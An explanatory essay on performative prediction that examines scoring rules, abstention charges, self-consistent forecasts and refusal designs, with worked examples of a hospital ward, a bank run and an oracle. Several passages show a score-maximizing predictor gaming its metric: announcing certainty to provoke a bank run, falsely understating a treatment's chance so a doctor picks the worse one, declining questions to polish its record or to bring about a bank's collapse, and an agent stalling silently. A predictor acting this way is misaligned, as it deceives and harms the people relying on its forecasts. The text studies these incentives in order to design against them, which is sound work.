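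A benchmark for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, also needs a rule for what counts as declining. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether 17 models hold back when they shouldn't act. In 17.8% of the runs where holding back was right, the agent took no harmful step but gave the user no sign that it had stopped. The benchmark counts this as a failure because the user has nothing to act on. If these runs got full credit, Kimi K2.5 would gain 24.1 percentage points on the main measure, which requires acting when appropriate as well as holding back. A scoring rule that treats doing nothing the same as a visible refusal can therefore make a stalled agent look careful.

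### What a skipped question costs a forecaster

A forecaster who can give any probability has less need to say "I don't know", because they can answer 50%. A good scoring rule for forecasts is *proper*, meaning that forecasters who can't affect the event do best on average by reporting what they believe. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a platform where people and AI systems compete at forecasting, shows that a simple rule may not be proper if it scores forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened. Under that rule, someone predicting whether a fair die will land on six would score 0.72 on average by reporting the true 17%, but 0.80 by reporting 5%.

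Metaculus uses scores based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. In its Baseline score, a forecast of 50% earns 0 whatever happens. A forecast of 80% earns 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it doesn't, so if 80% is right, it earns about 28 on average. An unanswered question also counts as 0, so an honest forecaster with sound beliefs does at least as well on average by answering as by skipping.

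Metaculus tournaments use a Peer score, which compares each forecast with everyone else's. Skipping a question still earns 0, but so does an average forecast, so anyone who expects to do worse than average on a question can expect a better score by skipping it. Metaculus counteracts this by dividing the prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total score, with nothing for negative totals. At 5 points per question, a forecaster who answers 40 questions totals 200 and wins four times as much as one who answers 20 and totals 100. Before March 2024, tournaments encouraged participation more directly, by multiplying a forecaster's result by the fraction of the time they had a forecast in place.

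Falling silent after making a forecast is different from skipping the question. A Metaculus forecast stands until the forecaster changes it, so someone who predicts 70% on Tuesday and does nothing on Wednesday is still scored on 70% for Wednesday. Under this rule, an AI predictor that stopped answering after new information arrived would be scored as if it had repeated its last forecast.

### Forecasts that pay by changing the outcome

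Proper scoring rules work because the forecaster can change the forecast but not the event. If the forecast affects the event, the forecaster can raise their score by making the event easier to predict.

Squared-error loss, also known as the Brier score, shows how. The forecaster announces q and loses (q − 1)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. If the event has probability p, the expected loss is:

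(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part measures how far the forecast q is from the true probability p. The second measures how uncertain the event is. The forecaster can't change that uncertainty for an eclipse or a die roll, so the best forecast is q = p. When people react to the forecast, p becomes f(q), and the choice of q affects both parts.

Suppose predicting a sold-out concert makes people hurry to buy tickets, so that the chance of selling out is f(q) = 0.64 + 0.2q, where q is the announced forecast. The only self-consistent forecast is 80%, with an expected loss of 0.16. If the forecaster announces 90% instead, the chance rises to 82% and the expected loss falls to about 0.154. The forecast is now 8 points too high, but the outcome is more predictable, which lowers the expected loss by more than the error raises it.

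Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there is some reaction function with only one self-consistent forecast where a different forecast scores higher. A rule is strictly proper if only the honest forecast gets the best expected score when forecasts don't affect outcomes. If reaction functions vary smoothly and at random, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it is a forecast of complete certainty. In their simulations with squared error, the forecast often differed from the true probability by more than 5 to 10 percentage points.

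In their bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. The expected squared-error loss is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%. Announcing 100% would make a run 94.6% likely and reduce the loss to 0.054, the lowest possible. A predictor that maximized its score would therefore announce that a run was certain, even though announcing 10% would have kept the risk at 10%. Under the logarithmic rule, which gives an infinite penalty for being certain and wrong, it would announce about 97% instead, which would help the bank very little.

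For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show how to design scoring rules that bring the highest-scoring forecast as close as desired to the true probability. But the designer has to know a limit on how steeply people's reactions change with the forecast, so the result doesn't cover reactions that jump, and no such rules exist for three or more outcomes. The problem also depends on how the predictor uses its score. A predictor that repeatedly adjusts its forecast to fit the latest outcomes, without accounting for how the forecast affected them, ends up at or near a self-consistent forecast in the settings they studied.

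Boeken and colleagues prove a related result for conditional forecasts. Even when a correct conditional forecast always exists, no ordinary scoring rule that meets a mild condition always gives its best expected score to a correct forecast.

Suppose a doctor asks for the chance of recovery under two treatments and chooses the one with the higher number. The true chances are 50% and 25%. If the forecaster reports them honestly, the doctor chooses the first treatment and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely reports 20% for the first treatment and accurately reports 25% for the second, the doctor chooses the second and the expected loss is only about 0.19. The patient gets the worse treatment, and the forecaster's record doesn't reveal the lie, because nobody learns what the first treatment would have done. Boeken and colleagues mention a similar case in which a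 forecaster invents a traffic jam to send drivers onto a road that is easier to predict.

They suggest two solutions. One is to reward the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out, for example with 1 point if the patient recovers. This removes the reason to steer the doctor to the worse treatment, though it doesn't penalize an exaggerated forecast that leads to the same choice. The other is to estimate how uncertain the event was and subtract that from the forecaster's loss, leaving only the part due to inaccuracy. The forecaster then gains nothing by making events more predictable.

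### One charge for two kinds of question

None of these rules lets the predictor decline. An operator can allow it to by setting an *abstention charge*, a fixed loss c for giving no forecast. The predictor then declines when its best available forecast has an expected loss greater than c, which is Chow's rule applied to probabilities.

On the ward question, where the risk is 80% if the announcement is at most 50% and 20% if it is higher, the best report is 50%. The predictor knows that the risk will then be 80%, so the expected loss is:

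(0.5 − 0.8)² + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25

An ordinary event with a probability of 80% carries an expected penalty of only 0.16. The other 0.09 arises because the predictor has to announce a number that is predictably wrong. The logarithmic rule also penalizes the predictor on the ward question. On Metaculus' Baseline score, the predictor's best expected score for that question is 0, the same as for skipping it, compared with about 28 points for an ordinary 80% event.

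With a charge of 0.2, the predictor declines the ward question, as the operator would want. But it also declines every ordinary question for which p(1 − p) is greater than 0.2, that is, every question with a probability between about 28% and 72%. If the true probabilities of ordinary questions are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it declines 45% of them, even though it could have given the correct probability for each one.

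A higher penalty helps with this ward, but not with milder cases. Suppose a second ward has a risk of 90% if the announced risk is at most 80%, and 70% if it is higher. No forecast is correct here either, but announcing 80% is wrong by only 10 points and gives a loss of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10.

| Abstention charge | Ordinary questions declined | First ward (loss 0.25) | Second ward (loss 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
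| 0.08 | 9% to 91% | declines | declines |
| 0.20 | 28% to 72% | declines | answers |
| 0.24 | 40% to 60% | declines | answers |
| 0.26 | none | answers | answers |

No single penalty for declining makes the predictor decline to forecast for both wards and still answer ordinary questions. Squared error combines the forecast's distance from the true probability with the randomness of the outcome, so a nearly even question can have as high an expected loss as one with no consistent answer. A 50% forecast has an expected loss of 0.25 for both a fair coin toss and the first ward, although it is exactly right for the coin and 30 points off for the ward.

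This also makes refusals hard to interpret. Suppose a predictor with a charge of 0.2 gets 980 ordinary questions, with probabilities spread evenly, and 20 questions like the first ward's, which have no consistent answer. It declines about 438 of the ordinary questions and all 20 of the others, so only about 4% of its refusals are for questions like the ward's. A user would reasonably take a refusal to mean that the event's probability was near 50%. For the ward, whose risk is 80% if nobody changes plans, that would be a serious mistake.

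Boeken and colleagues' second remedy, subtracting the uncertainty, separates the two kinds of question. It leaves an inaccuracy of 0.09 for the first ward, 0.01 for the second and zero for the coin toss. An operator can estimate this inaccuracy from repeated cases. If the predictor announced 50% on 20 similar weekends and the ward overflowed on 16, their formula gives (0.8 − 0.5)² − (0.8 × 0.2)/19, or about 0.08. For a coin that landed heads 10 times in 20, it gives about −0.01, which differs from zero only because of sampling error.

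An operator could then have the predictor decline only when the inaccuracy it can't avoid is above a limit such as 0.005. This rule would cover both wards and no ordinary question. But estimating the inaccuracy requires many similar cases with the same forecast, and an election or a run on a particular bank may happen only once. The operator also can't rely on this measure alone, because on ordinary questions a predictor can get zero inaccuracy by always announcing the long-run average, however little it knows about the specific case.

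### Silence that improves the record

A score can also create an incentive to decline that a predictor would not otherwise have. If training rewards a good record and barely penalizes declining, the predictor may learn to decline to improve its record. Suppose its operator publishes the average loss over answered questions only and doesn't penalize silence. A predictor that answers only when the probability is below 5% or above 95% will have an average loss under 0.05, better than a more useful system that attempts every question. The tiny model with the lowest hallucination rate led its table in much the same way.

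Penalizing each refusal removes the easiest way to gain from refusing, but the predictor may still gain from the refusal's effects on the world. The penalty is the same whether or not the event happens, so people's reactions to the refusal can't change the predictor's score on that question, but they may change its scores on other questions.

Suppose someone asks a predictor whether a bank is short of cash, which it puts at 30%, and then whether the bank will close by Friday. If the predictor answers the first question, its expected loss on that question is 0.21. Some depositors leave and the bank has a 50% chance of closing, so the expected loss on the second question is 0.25, for a total of 0.46. If the predictor refuses the first question, it takes a penalty of 0.3. Depositors panic and the bank is 95% likely to close, so the expected loss on the second question is only about 0.05, for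 a total of about 0.35. Refusing would be a mistake if only the first question counted, because the penalty is larger than the expected loss from answering. But a predictor that minimized its total loss would refuse, and so help to close the bank.

Raising the penalty for declining above about 0.41 would prevent this refusal, but it would also stop the predictor from ever declining because of its score, since forecasting even the first ward adds a penalty of only 0.25. A more direct solution is to score each question separately during training, so that a refusal earns no credit for making later questions easier. This may be hard if the same system answers thousands of related questions and its developers select it by its average score.

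Another approach is to have a separate program decide which forecasts to release, as in Bengio and colleagues' proposed design. The predictor would forecast every question and the operator would score all the forecasts, including the sealed ones, so neither the predictor nor the company could improve the published average by withholding forecasts on difficult questions. If the ward's managers infer nothing from a refusal, the right sealed forecast is 80%, and its expected penalty is 0.16, the same as for any other event with that probability.

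## Does counting silence as one more possible forecast restore a consistent answer?

An operator who lets a predictor decline gives it one more possible output. One might hope that this output succeeds on a bad weekend at the ward, when every number fails. Bengio and colleagues want any number their system releases to match what the system predicts will happen after the release, and they note that several numbers may meet this condition, or none. They don't set such a condition for "noprediction", the system's output when it declines.

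Whether silence can be consistent depends on what "consistent" means for an output that isn't a number. In the sense that matters most to people who have to plan, silence is generally inconsistent on the same questions as numerical forecasts, though there are exceptions. The arguments and calculations below are new unless a paper is named.

### Three meanings of "consistent"

A number q is self-consistent if f(q) = q, but silence supplies no number to put into the equation. Counting silence as consistent because it can't be wrong would give a perfect record to a predictor that declined every question. Oesterheld and colleagues wanted forecasts to be self-consistent so that people could rely on them when making decisions, and silence gives people no forecast to rely on.

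A more demanding standard is based on what people believe after the predictor declines. They still have some probability b in mind for the event, and acting on it may change the event's chances. Silence is consistent in this sense if b is still correct after people have acted. This is the closest match to f(q) = q because it applies the self-consistency condition to a belief instead of a forecast.

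Like a forecast, the refusal rule is consistent if it is still true once people know it. Suppose the operator announces that the predictor stays silent exactly when no forecast is self-consistent. The announcement may change how people treat the predictor's numbers, and so change which questions have a self-consistent forecast.

On a bad weekend, managers at the ward who know the rule still relax if they hear 50% or less and still call in nurses if they hear more, so the predictor still has no correct number to announce.

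The rule can fail in other cases, such as a ward where every weekend is bad and managers trust a forecaster only if it has forecast regularly for the past year. If the predictor announces a risk every week, they trust its numbers, no number is correct, and the rule requires silence. If it has been silent for a year, they would ignore any number it announced, and the risk would stay at 80%. A forecast of 80% would then be correct, so the rule would require one. The predictor could follow the rule only by alternating between forecasting and silence as the managers' trust came and went. Logicians face a similar problem with the liar sentence, "this sentence is false". They can call it neither true nor false, but the paradox returns with "this sentence is not true", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) explains.

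A true rule doesn't guarantee correct beliefs either. Managers who know the rule learn from a refusal that the weekend is bad and that any number would have been wrong, but they still have to judge how likely an overflow is.

### Why a correct belief is as hard to find as a correct number

Suppose that three things hold:

- People who hear a number believe it.
- What people do depends only on how likely they think the event is.
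- All the questions that the predictor declines have the same reaction function f.

Silence can then leave people with a correct belief only if the predictor could have announced a self-consistent number instead. If people think the event has probability b after a refusal, they act as they would have on hearing the forecast b, so the event's actual probability becomes f(b). Their belief is correct only if f(b) = b, which is also the condition for b to be a self-consistent forecast. If the predictor declined because no number meets that condition, any probability people assign to the event after the refusal will be wrong.

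If the ward's managers take a refusal to mean a risk of 50% or less, they do nothing, and the risk is 80%. If they take it to mean more than 50%, they call in nurses, and the risk is 20%. Thinking harder doesn't help, because a manager who expects an 80% risk plans to call in nurses, realises that this will lower the risk to 20%, decides the nurses aren't needed, and so expects 80% again.

The result limits what the managers can correctly believe, but the predictor can still make a correct private forecast. If the managers ignore the refusal, the private forecast of 80% is correct, but only because the managers' belief is wrong. They would have called in nurses if they had known the forecast.

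### Why fixed-point theorems don't help

The theorem that guarantees a self-consistent forecast when reactions are continuous doesn't extend to a list of outputs that includes silence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the theorem with a pencil line that has to touch the diagonal of a square. In that picture, silence would be a separate dot beside the square. The dot can be at any height, because people can react to silence in any way, but it doesn't fill the gap where the ward's line jumps over the diagonal.

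Mathematicians call such a dot an isolated point. Every function is continuous there, because a jump requires other points nearby to jump from. The theorem's continuity condition is therefore always met at silence, but this doesn't help guarantee a correct forecast. Suppose a predictor can output only "yes" or "no", both isolated points, and people always do the opposite of what it forecasts. Their reaction is technically continuous, yet neither forecast is correct. Brouwer's theorem excludes such cases by requiring the possible outputs to form a single piece without holes, but numbers plus silence form two pieces.

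Silence also can't be a fixed point, which is an output that the reaction function returns unchanged. The reaction to silence is always a probability, such as 80%. The operator could declare silence to be its own correct answer, but that would only restate that a predictor can't be wrong if it asserts nothing.

### Declining other questions too

The negative result assumes that all declined questions are of the same kind. Suppose instead that half are about bad weekends at the ward and half are about events that have a 10% probability no matter how people react. Suppose also that people can't tell which kind of question they have asked.

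If people take silence to mean 45%, which is below the ward managers' cut-off, the managers do nothing and the ward overflows 80% of the time. The fixed events happen 10% of the time. On average, the events that the predictor declines to forecast therefore happen (80% + 10%)/2 = 45% of the time, just as people believed. The earlier rule of declining on every weekend flagged by the flu figures worked the same way.

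Pooling works only if the ward's bad weekends are a small enough share of the declined questions. If that share is w, the average is 0.1 + 0.7w when managers do nothing and 0.1 + 0.1w when they act.

| Share of refusals about bad weekends | Average if managers do nothing | Average if managers call in nurses | Belief that is correct on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 12% | 24% |
| 50% | 45% | 15% | 45% |
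| 57% | 50% | 16% | 50% |
| 70% | 59% | 17% | none |
| 100% | 80% | 20% | none |

When the share is above about 57%, there is again no consistent answer. At 70%, for example, managers who do nothing should put the probability at 59%, which would lead them to act. If they act, they should put it at 17%, which would lead them to stop.

Even when pooling gives people a belief that is correct on average, it leaves them with larger errors about individual events than a predictor that always answers would. With an even mix, people are 35 percentage points too low about each bad weekend and 35 points too high about each fixed event. If the predictor had announced 50% for the ward and 10% for the fixed events, it would have been 30 points off for the ward and exactly right for the fixed events, for an average error of 15 points instead of 35.

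The choice of other questions also affects what happens at the ward. Suppose the operator declines to forecast the bad weekends and an equal number of unrelated events that each have a fixed probability of 90%. If people take silence to mean 55%, managers call in nurses, the ward overflows on 20% of those weekends, and the average across all the declined questions is (20% + 90%)/2 = 55%. People are again right on average, but far fewer patients are without a bed. An operator could therefore steer the managers by choosing which unrelated questions to decline, and nobody who checked only the average would notice.

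People also have to stay unaware of which kind of question they have asked, which is unlikely at a real hospital. Suppose a manager sees on Thursday that the ward is nearly full, and this raises the chance of a bad weekend after a refusal from 50% to 60%. The manager's estimate of the overflow risk if nobody acts then rises from 45% to 52%, just above the cut-off, so the manager calls in nurses and the belief is no longer correct.

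### Right on average or right each time

Whether 45% is a correct belief in the pooled example depends on the standard. Economists who study disclosure ask only for a correct average. In the model of Bertomeu and colleagues, the price that investors pay for a silent firm has to equal the average value of the firms that stay silent:

P(silence) = E(value | silence)

In the earlier example where a quarter of sellers don't know their product's value, buyers pay 1/3 when a seller is silent. On average, that is too little for the sellers who don't know and too much for those hiding a low value. Economists still call this an equilibrium because no buyer could do better with the same information. By that standard, pooled silence about the ward is also consistent.

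Bertomeu and colleagues prove that their model always has an equilibrium, but the ward has none once bad weekends make up more than 57% of refusals. In their model, the price investors give a silent firm affects which firms stay silent but not what any firm is worth. A belief about the ward changes the risk itself, so the correct average can jump as the belief crosses the managers' cut-off.

Managers who learn from experience can end up right on average without any pooling. Suppose the predictor declines only on bad weekends, and the managers have no theory about why. They record how often the ward has overflowed after a refusal, and they call in nurses when that share is above 50%. At first the ward overflows on most of these weekends, so the share rises above 50% and they start calling in nurses. Overflows become rarer, the share falls below 50%, and they stop. Over the years the share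 settles near 50%, and they call in nurses about half the time. The share is then accurate for past weekends overall, but it predicts the next one poorly because the risk will be either 80% or 20%, depending on whether they call in nurses.

Perdomo produces the same pattern on purpose, with a predictor that randomises between two numbers on either side of a jump. The two numbers must be very close. If they were 40% and 60%, anyone could sort the weekends by forecast and find that the ward overflowed far more often after the lower one. As the numbers get closer, tests that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike become less able to tell them apart.

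The reaction in Perdomo's proof is much milder than the ward's. The event's probability is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. Every forecast is wrong by just one point. So a question can lack a self-consistent forecast and still have an answer that is good enough for almost any purpose.

### When people act on more than a probability

Earlier, managers who knew that the predictor declined only on bad weekends responded to a refusal by calling in nurses, which lowered the risk to 20%. If they take their own decision into account, they correctly believe that the risk is 20%. This seems to contradict the negative result, because announcing 20% would have made them relax and raised the risk to 80%.

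These managers consider more than how likely they think an overflow is. They also know that the weekend is bad and that the risk would be 80% if they did nothing. They expect only a 20% risk, but they keep the nurses because they know the nurses are the reason it is so low. The second assumption behind the result is therefore false for them, and when the predictor is silent, their belief is correct on every bad weekend, not just on average.

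Silence helps because managers learn from it that the weekend is bad. They would learn the same thing from a red lamp that the predictor switched on for bad weekends. An announcement of 20% would also work if everyone understood it to mean "20%, provided that you call in the nurses". The bare number fails because managers take it as a reason to relax.

A fixed routine can have the same effect. Suppose the hospital's rules require extra nurses whenever no forecast has arrived by noon on Friday. Anyone who knows the routine can correctly expect a 20% risk after a refusal. But that expectation may be correct only while nobody presents it as a forecast. If a local newspaper works out the 20% figure and prints it, and the managers treat it as a forecast and cancel the extra nurses, the risk rises to 80%.

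An example from Heitzig has the same feature. A founder asks an AI oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much effort and money everyone puts in. If the oracle refuses to answer, the startup has a 40% chance of success. If it announces 40%, the chance falls to about 31%, because in this example hearing that forecast discourages people more than a refusal does. People who infer 40% from the refusal are therefore right, even though announcing 40% would have misled them.

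Silence can also succeed when any number the predictor announced would be wrong because people distort the numbers they hear. Suppose the managers of another ward act only if they think the risk is above 90%. The risk is 80% if they do nothing and 20% if they act. They believe the predictor always understates risks, so they add 20 points to whatever it announces. If it announces 70% or less, they do nothing and the risk is 80%. If it announces more than 70%, they act and the risk is 20%, so no number is correct. But if they have learned from past weekends that a refusal means a risk of 80%, they do nothing after a refusal and the risk is 80%.

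The problem here is that the managers misinterpret the predictor's numbers, and silence avoids this. Announcing 60% would also have led them to the correct belief of 80%, but the announcement would have been false. Silence is the predictor's only output that leaves the managers with the right belief without a false statement. The better long-term remedy is to convince the managers that the predictor doesn't play risks down, since 80% would then be a self-consistent forecast.

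### When people split at the cut-off

The ward has no self-consistent forecast because the managers do nothing at exactly 50% and act at anything higher. Suppose instead that they toss a coin to decide whether to act when they think the risk is exactly 50%. The risk is 80% if they do nothing and 20% if they act, so it averages 50%. Silence that leaves them thinking 50% is now consistent, but so is an announcement of 50%. More generally, if people act only on the probability they have in mind, and a split between actions makes some belief correct after silence, the predictor could have announced that belief as a number, so counting silence as a forecast doesn't help.

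The accuracy of each announcement depends on who tosses the coin. In Perdomo's method the predictor tosses it, and each announcement at the ward is then about 30 points off. If the managers toss it after hearing 50%, the announcement is exactly right, because nobody knows how the coin will land when the forecast is announced.

The managers also have to split between acting and waiting in the right proportion. If their cut-off were 40%, they would have to act two-thirds of the time when the forecast is exactly 40%, since 80% − (2/3 × 60%) = 40%. Managers who are indifferent between acting and waiting have no reason of their own to choose two-thirds over any other share. A crowd with varied cut-offs avoids this problem, because the share who act rises gradually with the forecast.

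Computer scientists have used a similar split to avoid a stricter version of the problem. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes an oracle that answers questions about programs, including programs that can consult the oracle. A program can ask whether it will itself output 1 and then do the opposite of what the oracle answers, so any fixed answer would be wrong.

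Their oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?" If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random. For the contrary program, p is one half. The oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, so the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the only case where random answers are allowed. They prove that an oracle with this freedom can handle all such questions at once, without refusing any.

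This solution suits programs that do exactly what the oracle's answer dictates. At the ward, a yes or no to "Is the risk above 50%?" would play the same role as the oracle's answer. If managers called in nurses after every yes, the risk after each yes would be 20%. The answer would be one toss of a fair coin, so managers who took it as news about the weekend ahead would be badly misled.

### Answering with a set of probabilities

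Heitzig extends the list of outputs much further by letting the oracle answer with any set of probabilities. Heitzig is more concerned about questions with several self-consistent forecasts than questions with none, because an oracle that can choose between forecasts can influence what happens. In the founder's example, 10%, 80% and 90% would each become correct if announced, and her question doesn't indicate which one to pick. The oracle could instead answer with a set that covers these possibilities, without choosing between them.

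Let f(C) be the event's probability after the oracle announces C, a set of probabilities. The simplest test of consistency is whether f(C) is in C. The answer "anywhere from 0% to 100%" always passes because it includes every probability. The empty set, which Heitzig suggests reading as a refusal to answer, always fails because it has no members.

The result of the simple test depends on how silence is represented. A refusal could reasonably be represented as the empty set, meaning "no probability is admissible", or as the full range, meaning "I rule nothing out". For every question, the empty set fails the test and the full range passes, however people react. An operator therefore cannot use the test to tell whether silence would mislead the managers of a particular ward. For that, the operator has to ask what the managers will believe and do.

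Heitzig's stronger test allows for people who narrow an answer down. Someone who hears "10% or 90%" may settle on 90% and act on that. The answer should hold up however people narrow it, and it should contain no value that couldn't come about in this way. In symbols, a set is strongly self-consistent if:

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

A strongly self-consistent answer C has to be exactly the set of outcomes that can follow when people act on some subset of C. The empty set, which represents a refusal, is a subset of every set, so C has to include f(∅), the probability that a refusal would bring about. The empty set contains nothing, so refusal can never be a strongly self-consistent answer.

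A strongly self-consistent set always exists, even if people's reactions change abruptly. The proof uses the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which doesn't require continuity, as Brouwer's theorem does, but does require an operation that preserves order. Here the operation takes a set and returns all the outcomes that can follow from its parts. A larger set includes all the parts of a smaller one, so enlarging a set never removes outcomes. The theorem therefore guarantees a smallest set that the operation leaves unchanged. Heitzig proposes that the oracle always report this set, so it has no choice about what to report. If people's reactions don't affect the event, the set contains only the ordinary forecast, a single number.

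The construction gives the ward a consistent answer, "20% or 80%", although Heitzig's paper doesn't include this calculation. Suppose the managers do nothing after a refusal, so f(∅) is 80% and the set must contain 80%. Someone who narrows the answer to 80% calls in nurses, which lowers the risk to 20%, so the set must also contain 20%. Someone who narrows it to 20% does nothing, which leads back to 80%. Managers who act on the pair as a whole either call in nurses or don't, so the outcome is again 20% or 80%. The pair is the same if the managers respond to a refusal by calling in nurses.

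A longer list of outputs can restore consistency where no single number works, but the useful addition is the pair of numbers, not silence. The pair tells managers more than "anywhere from 0% to 100%" does. That range passes the simple test at the ward but fails the strong one because, for example, no reading of it leads to a risk of 50%. The conditional forecast is more useful than the pair because it gives the same two numbers and states which action each goes with.

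People's reaction to silence can affect the answer even when the oracle never declines. Heitzig's procedure for finding the smallest set starts from the outcome of a refusal and adds the outcomes that would follow from announcing it. In the founder's case, the starting point is 40%. Announcing 40% would lead to about 31%, announcing 31% to about 23%, and so on towards 10%. The resulting set includes 10% but not 80% or 90%, although announcing either of those would also make it come true. If a refusal left the startup with an 85% chance instead, a similar calculation would give a set entirely between 85% and 90%.

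Heitzig therefore offers a second version that also includes every self-consistent number. For the founder, it gives a range from 10% to 90%, which tells her very little. The answer must still include the outcome of a refusal, so if a refusal left the startup with a 5% chance, it would have to include 5% as well. Both versions require the oracle to predict correctly how she and her investors would react to a refusal that it will never give.

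## When is declining still the right output?

When no number can be correct, silence usually can't leave people with a correct belief either, so declining needs another justification. Four criteria help compare silence with the alternatives: whether the output is true, how it affects the event, what people infer from it, and how much it lets the system steer events. These criteria can conflict, since a false alarm may save lives and an accurate answer may start a bank run.

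### How one design decides what to release

Bengio and colleagues propose a system whose core, the Predictor, learns to match the probabilities that a fixed set of data supports. Nothing in training rewards the Predictor for what happens after people read its answers. A separate layer, the scaffold, decides what to release, using explicit criteria that people can audit.

The scaffold first looks for a self-consistent forecast. If Q(event | announce q) is the Predictor's estimate of the event's probability once the system has announced q, the scaffold needs a number for which:

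q = Q(event | announce q)

This is the condition f(q) = q, with the system's estimate of people's reactions in place of their real ones. If several numbers meet it, the scaffold may choose the one with the lowest predicted harm. In the earlier bank-run example, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all come true, it could announce 10%. If no number meets the condition, the scaffold can release one that roughly minimises the gap between q and the estimated f(q). So the lack of a correct forecast alone doesn't make this system decline.

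The system then applies its harm test to the chosen number. If H is the harm that its designers have named and logit(p) is the log-odds of p, announcing q instead of declining changes the log-odds of H by:

Δ = logit Q(H | announce q) − logit Q(H | "noprediction")

The system withholds q if Δ is at least α, a threshold the operator sets. In practice α has to be above zero, because at zero the system would also withhold every number that made no difference to H.

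The test is strict about rare harms because it uses log-odds. A rise from 1% to 3% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 75%, although the first adds 2 percentage points and the second adds 25. This strictness suits a disaster that should almost never happen better than it suits a hospital ward that often nearly overflows.

Bengio and colleagues caution that the test assumes withholding is the conservative option, because people do nothing when the system abstains. They write that choosing the threshold requires a separate analysis when abstaining carries its own risk. The hospital ward is one such case.

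### The harm test at the ward

On a bad weekend, the gap between the forecast and the risk is smallest, at 30 percentage points, when the system forecasts 50%. If the managers treat silence as no news, the risk of overflow is 80% whether the system announces 50% or declines. Δ is then zero, so the system releases 50% even though it predicts that number will be wrong, and the managers do nothing.

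If the system announced 51% instead, the managers would call in nurses and the risk would fall to 20%, a gap of 31 points. The two announcements are almost equally inaccurate but have opposite effects. A scaffold that only roughly minimises the gap could release either, so a rounding convention might decide whether patients get beds. Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to choose based on both the size of the gap and the predicted harm, but don't rank them. An operator should decide in advance which takes priority, because otherwise whoever adjusts the scaffold can change what happens on the ward through what looks like a minor rounding adjustment.

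Now suppose the system announced a risk of 90%. The managers would act, and the risk would fall from 80% under silence to 20%. The change in log-odds is:

logit(0.2) − logit(0.8) ≈ −1.39 − 1.39 ≈ −2.8

The harm test would pass this false warning because it blocks only numbers that increase the harm. The earlier search for the smallest gap rules the warning out, since 90% is 70 points too high. If an operator skipped that search and released whichever number had the lowest predicted harm, the system would announce false numbers whenever they lowered the predicted harm. A harm test can't ensure that forecasts are honest, so the operator has to ensure that separately.

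The result also depends on which harm the designers name. Suppose postponing operations raises the chance that a patient's condition seriously worsens from 1% to 5%. If the designers define H as that worsening, the false warning raises the log-odds of H by about 1.7, and a threshold of 1 would block the warning. Bengio and colleagues consider the choice of H a difficult moral question and leave it to people.

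False warnings also reduce trust in later ones. If the system announced a 90% chance of overflow on ten bad weekends and the ward overflowed on only two, the managers would have good reason to stop believing it, because accurate 90% forecasts would produce so few overflows less than once in a million times. The managers might then ignore the next warning, and the test leaves out that harm if H covers only this weekend.

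If the managers read silence as a warning, the test gives the opposite result for the honest attempt at a forecast. The risk is 20% after silence and 80% after the system announces 50%, so Δ is about +2.8 and the system withholds the number. If the Predictor thinks there is only a 30% chance that they will read silence this way, the risk after silence is 62% and Δ is about 0.9, so the system declines if the threshold is 0.5 and answers if it is 1. The system may have had few chances to learn how people react to silence.

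An operator can make silence the conservative option rather than assume it already is. In the proposed design, "noprediction" can trigger a safe fallback, such as the hospital routine of calling in nurses when no forecast arrives, though some of those shifts will be unnecessary.

### When the audience knows the rule

The harm test compares announcing q with declining this one question, while keeping the rule for every other question unchanged. But people who know the rule can infer from a refusal that the system predicted harm from answering.

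Suppose a run has a 60% chance of happening if the system announces that a bank is short of cash, but only a 5% chance if it stays silent and people read nothing into the silence. Δ is about 3.3, so the system declines. It still gives reassuring answers about sound banks, and depositors eventually learn that silence means trouble. Silence now also leads to a run 60% of the time, so Δ drops to zero and the system starts to answer. After that, the few remaining refusals come from things like missing data, people stop reading anything into them, and the system has reason to decline again. If the Predictor keeps up with people's reactions, the rule never settles on either answering or declining, for much the same reason that the ward has no correct number.

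Bengio and colleagues also define a broader measure that could detect this problem. It compares the log-odds of H under the system's entire release policy with the log-odds if the system never made predictions. People learn nothing from a system that is always silent, so this comparison includes whatever they learn from the pattern of answers and refusals. The measure also matters because small increases can accumulate. If 30 releases each raise the log-odds of a harm by 0.1 and the effects add up, a 1% risk becomes about 17%.

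The paper says someone must check or assume this condition for each deployment, because passing the test on every question doesn't guarantee it. For questions about banks, an operator could use the comparison before launch to decide whether a simulatable refusal rule would be safer than declining case by case.

### What else the predictor could output

As an example of conditional forecasts, Boeken and colleagues cite climate scientists' projections of temperature at different levels of air pollution. An interval forecast such as "20% to 80%" includes the ward's risk whatever the managers do, but they can't tell from it which end to plan for. A randomized forecast can be right on average over many weekends while misleading the managers about each weekend.

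The table compares silence, single numbers and a conditional forecast on a bad weekend. It assumes that managers call in nurses when they hear the conditional forecast.

| Output | Accuracy | Risk of overflow | What managers conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence, taken as no news | No claim | 80% | Nothing new |
| Silence, taken as a warning | No claim | 20% | The weekend is bad |
| "50%" | 30 points too low | 80% | They needn't act |
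| "51%" | 31 points too high | 20% | They should act |
| "90%" | 70 points too high | 20% | An overflow is almost certain |
| "80% if nobody acts, 20% if you call in nurses" | Correct | 20% | Their decision determines the risk |

The conditional forecast does best on all four criteria. It is true, it lowers the risk, it doesn't leave managers guessing at hidden meanings, and it leaves the decision to them. A system that could choose freely among the other outputs could bring about either outcome, so it would in effect be running the ward.

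Conditional forecasts work less well for the bank. "A 2% chance of failure if depositors stay and 95% if they run" may be correct, but it reminds each depositor to leave before the others do. Silence is easier to defend here because even a true and complete answer could cause the bank to fail.

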